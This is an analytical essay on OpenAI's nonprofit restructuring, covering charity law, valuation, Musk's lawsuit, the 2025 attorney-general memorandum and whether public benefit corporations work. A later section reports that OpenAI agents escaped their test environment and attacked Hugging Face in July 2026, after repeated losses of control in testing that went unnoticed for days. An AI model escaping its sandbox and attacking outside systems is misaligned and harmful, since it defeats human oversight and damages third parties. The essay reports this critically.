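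The regulation also accepts offers from open bidding as evidence of value. Early reports suggested a price of about $40 billion for the nonprofit's holding, a figure that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*. In February 2025, Musk made an unsolicited bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit arm, according to the podcast Capitalisn't. He was a competitor suing to stop the restructuring, so he had reasons to bid high that were unrelated to the asset's value. But the board could hardly have accepted $40 billion afterwards without explaining, in the written record that Jones recommended, why it had disregarded an offer more than twice as large.

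### Can a charity sell control of its mission?

Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of UCLA's law school thought the law required more than a fair price. In a February 2025 Bloomberg Law article, they argued that founders make a public promise when they state a charity's purpose, and that a board cannot redirect the assets simply because someone has paid for them. A court typically has to approve a change of purpose. It first asks whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful and, if so, whether the new purpose is as near as possible to the old one.

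OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. That purpose is neither unlawful nor impossible. Nor is it wasteful, since a purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than it needs, and OpenAI said it had too little. The remaining ground was impracticability, which courts rarely find. Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit control would be enough to show it, because the charity exists to protect humanity rather than to win the race to AGI. They also thought that OpenAI's proposed grants for health care, education and science were too far from the original purpose.

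OpenAI's founding documents support them. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes a clause under which the charity's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to advancing safe AI research, which is narrower than a promise to use it for any good cause. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, made the same argument on behalf of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. Its signatories' main question was whether the restructuring would advance or threaten the charity's purpose.

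This complicates any attempt to put a price on control. Weissman's 20% is the sort of premium a commercial buyer might pay for the extra profit that comes with running a company. But the charity's control was valuable to the public because it let the board delay a dangerous product or give up profit. No buyer would pay for the loss of that protection, so fair market value excludes that loss. If the danger is as serious as OpenAI's founders believed, the loss could be far larger than any price on offer.

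Chan Loui and Horwitz would still have let the charity give up its position as parent company if it received fair market value, including payment for lost control and a share of future gains. It would also have needed enough cash to operate and a board on which most members had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work would have had to include monitoring and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI. There is a reasonable case for such an exchange, since an independent charity with tens of billions of dollars might have done more for AI safety than a board that dismissed Altman but could not keep him from returning.

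Jones's Bloomberg Law article barely discusses any of this. He wrote that directors may decide, "for business or regulatory reasons", that another legal form would serve their work better, then went straight to the terms of sale. His rule that the proceeds stay charitable would prevent Altman from keeping them, but it would not stop the charity from spending them all on hospitals. In fairness, the article is about a tax requirement, and federal tax law lets a charity change from one charitable purpose to another fairly freely. But his forecast also covered state law, where the objection about purpose is strongest, and neither of the steps he based the forecast on would resolve that objection.

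Jones comes closer to an answer in his essay, where he accepted OpenAI's claim that it could not raise enough capital as a charity and wrote that the limits on sharing profit had made its pursuit of the public good "futile". A lawyer could argue from this that OpenAI's charitable purpose had become impracticable, but the argument would work only if that purpose required OpenAI to build the most advanced AI itself. Chan Loui and Horwitz quote the certificate of incorporation as including "conducting and/or funding" research, and a charity can fund research without keeping up with Google. Jones also did not test OpenAI's claim about capital, because he had chosen to take its directors at their word.

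In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control, so no court ever ruled on the argument. Jones had predicted that the sale would probably go smoothly if the board took his two precautions, but it never took place in that form.

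## Who could hold OpenAI to its purpose, and can a public benefit corporation keep it?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California helped defeat the plan to end the charity's control. They had standing to enforce a charity's purpose, which donors such as Musk usually lack. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. The IRS can tax insiders or revoke a charity's tax exemption, but it cannot order directors to pursue the mission.

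Jones's essay does not discuss standing or the attorneys general. His other remarks imply that he expected the government to enforce OpenAI's purpose, since he thought questions from the IRS would make the board careful and fear of an investigation would keep the price generous.

Jones also told Hetzner in November 2024 that the priority of the nonprofit's goal was probably one reason for the government's silence. By then, two state attorneys general were already looking into OpenAI's plans. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review of the restructuring on 9 October. Rob Bonta of California later said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated the plans for a year and a half, which puts the start in about April 2024.

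Jones was not strictly wrong, because neither inquiry was a lawsuit and both concerned the planned change rather than the joint venture he was defending. But Bonta's office had told Fortune that it does not comment on investigations, so its silence was poor evidence that it was satisfied.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked California to make him a relator, a private person who may bring a case in the attorney general's name. The attorney general's office refused in April 2025 and told him that questions about OpenAI's tax exemption were for the IRS, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). He asked again, and in June a supervising deputy replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", MLex reported in *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

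That left Musk with claims of his own. One was that his donations had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. Another was that he and Altman had made a binding "founding agreement" in 2015 to set up a nonprofit, to which he gave $44 million over five years. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* explains why the second claim interested donors. Gift agreements are often hard to enforce, but people who make a contract can normally sue on it. (The group has an interest here, since it promotes a model law that would let more donors sue.)

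The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to freeze the restructuring but let the case go to trial. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. It answered only the statute of limitations questions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge upheld the verdict. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the result set a precedent "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

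So the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. The filing deadline is also a serious obstacle for any donor who is allowed to sue. Charities tend to drift from their purposes over years, so a donor who sues early has little evidence to show a jury, and waiting for more may mean missing the deadline.

Rose Chan Loui said in the podcast *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI* that a court could also appoint a "special interest party" to protect the public if a judge thought an attorney general was failing to act for political reasons. Nobody had to test this on the restructuring, because both attorneys general acted.

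### What the attorneys general obtained

In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, value the charity's assets and give them to charities independent of OpenAI. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for that decision. OpenAI's lawyers also mention the two attorneys general's offices, along with consultations with civic leaders. Musk's pending trial may also have influenced the decision.

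OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition ten days after the announcement. They wrote that the new plan was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". The nonprofit would appoint the new PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and could veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. The lawyers compared OpenAI to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whose charity controls a for-profit company.

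The letter is right that the charity itself was not converting. The Mozilla comparison is weaker, because Mozilla's foundation owns all of its company and has no outside shareholders to satisfy. The lawyers denied that there would be a sale, but they also wrote that the nonprofit would exchange its economic interests for shares, and it could lose a great deal if it got too few. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to help her analyse the deal.

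A follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), the group behind the April open letter, said the revised plan "might be a step in the right direction". OpenAI had published few details, so the group assessed what Delaware law would require by default. The law requires directors of a public benefit corporation only to balance the mission against other interests, so they may favor those interests over the mission.

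The terms OpenAI accepted in October go well beyond this. Bonta's office set them out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions. The memorandum has 21 numbered commitments, beginning with a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California.

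Most importantly, on safety and security matters the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board.

Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with the earlier arrangements:

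| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Control of management | No more than a minority shareholder's | Appoints the PBC's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

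The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares, so outsiders could not tell whether the new stake made up for the lost right to profits above the caps. The group also worried that the nonprofit, whose committee is supposed to restrain the company, now has a financial reason to prefer speed to caution.

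The group wrote that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the mission, but that the result was much better than the original proposal. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, was harsher and dismissed a "hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Jennings's review had lasted more than a year, though OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction only about two weeks before the memorandum.

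The nonprofit's control in practice is harder to judge. All but one of its directors also sat on the PBC's board when the deal closed. The nonprofit's board can dismiss the company's directors, so these people would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. OpenAI agreed to two modest remedies for this structural conflict. It would add a second director who serves only the nonprofit within a year, and it would train the directors who sit on both boards annually in their separate duties.

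The PBC's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This would have been hard to do if the nonprofit, which held 26%, opposed it. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining votes, which they could not have reached without Microsoft's 27%. This protection will weaken if new share issues dilute the nonprofit's stake.

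The attorneys general can now monitor the business more closely. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. Either party to the memorandum can take a dispute over it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but donors and taxpayers are not parties.

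### The first lawsuits under the new structure

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also writes that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem, which it said "every major AI lab" faced.

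Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any company, whether or not a charity controls it. The complaint's opening pages do not mention the 2025 memorandum, although the events are clearly within the memorandum's subject. The nonprofit's safety committee is supposed to oversee how OpenAI both develops and releases models. Not For Private Gain had warned that part-time directors could not do this without full-time staff and outside experts.

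The dispute over information is a bad sign for the memorandum. OpenAI had promised to keep Bonta's office informed about its operations, but he now alleges in his complaint that it has met his subpoenas by continuing to "stonewall efforts" to assess the problem. If he is right, regular meetings with executives did not get him the information he needed.

A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had reached court first. Two of its members had signed Not For Private Gain's statement. The group sued both OpenAI bodies in September under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit relies on a new state law that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls it "completely without merit". Because the claim is about hacking, the group does not have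 to show that it is entitled to enforce a charity's purpose.

### Is a public benefit corporation more than lip service?

Jones wrote his essay to ask whether public benefit corporations can work at all. He sees the form as an expression of "faith in human character", and OpenAI as evidence about whether investors deserve that faith.

Jones thought OpenAI should have been an easy case, because profit and mission mostly coincided and the cap seemed to cost investors little. Investors still insisted on removing the cap. He inferred that investors will put profit first well before it clashes outright with the public good. If so, the good intentions of investors in a public benefit corporation, who are only required to consider the public, may amount to "mere lip service".

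Jones would keep the public benefit corporation (PBC) anyway. He argues that companies can meet the minimum standard set by ordinary law and still do great harm. His example is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, which he says broke no criminal laws. He is wrong about that, because Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2020, but the plea came long after most of the harm, so his point about the limits of the law holds. PBC advocates ask for more than the legal minimum, and Jones considers that effort "worthwhile" even if it depends on faith alone.

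Jones admits that his evidence comes from a single company, and it does not quite fit his conclusion that people instinctively reject even theoretical limits on profit. If they did, it is hard to see why anyone invested in OpenAI in 2019. Investors accepted the cap for years and put in billions of dollars, even though OpenAI had warned them that it might never make a profit. A better reading is that they tolerated the cap until the sums grew and rivals offered better terms.

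OpenAI's lawyers gave a more mundane explanation than selfishness. They wrote that many potential investors had declined because of OpenAI's unusual equity, which the company had also blamed before. An investor can dislike a stake that is hard to value without objecting to charity. The lawyers were trying to persuade a regulator and may have put the matter favorably, but their explanation is plausible.

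Jones also treated the cap and the charity's governance as one package that investors would not accept, but investors got rid of only the cap. Perhaps they never much minded the charity's power to appoint the company's directors. Or perhaps, closer to Jones's view, they did not expect charity directors who also sat on the company's board to use that power against them.

The essay's main omission is the role of the state. Jones describes a contest between investors' selfishness and directors' good intentions, and he expects selfishness to win. Then two public officials forced OpenAI to accept terms that neither side had proposed in December 2024. Their intervention hardly refutes his view of human nature, since good intentions needed outside help, but it makes OpenAI a poor guide to other PBCs. A PBC that began as an ordinary business has no charity above it for an attorney general to protect.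 If its directors neglect the public, only shareholders can sue them, and shareholders may gain from the neglect. OpenAI at least has a large shareholder with a legal duty to the mission.

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI started with a mission and used the form to legitimise profit, according to the abstract on LexBlog. The legal protections that usually shelter PBC directors who give up some profit for the public good therefore shelter OpenAI's directors when they give up some of the mission for profit. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and OpenAI's mission is so broad that there is no benchmark for whether its directors have balanced it fairly against profit.

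The October terms partly answer this objection, because directors may not weigh anything against the mission when they make decisions about safety. The objection still applies to the rest of OpenAI's business. Not For Private Gain similarly regretted that the rule did not cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could easily conflict with the public's.

Goldblatt doubts that even stricter rules would be enough. He notes that Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026, while OpenAI did not visibly do so, even though OpenAI had the more elaborate governance structure. He attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leadership. Two companies are a small sample, but his conclusion is close to Jones's idea that a PBC is only as good as the people in it. Goldblatt still thinks structure can make failures visible and give them consequences.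 The Hugging Face attack is a discouraging sign for visibility, because OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done from Hugging Face, days later.

Jones and Goldblatt both worry mainly about pressure from outside the mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, raises the opposite problem, that a mission's guardians can override investors and still get safety wrong. It argues that the directors who dismissed Altman almost wiped out the investors and may have made OpenAI less safe. The 2025 restructuring does little to prevent a repeat, because the foundation appoints every PBC director and the law lets those directors put the mission ahead of profit. Stronger control by the charity would protect the public from greedy investors, but not from a well-meaning board's bad decisions.
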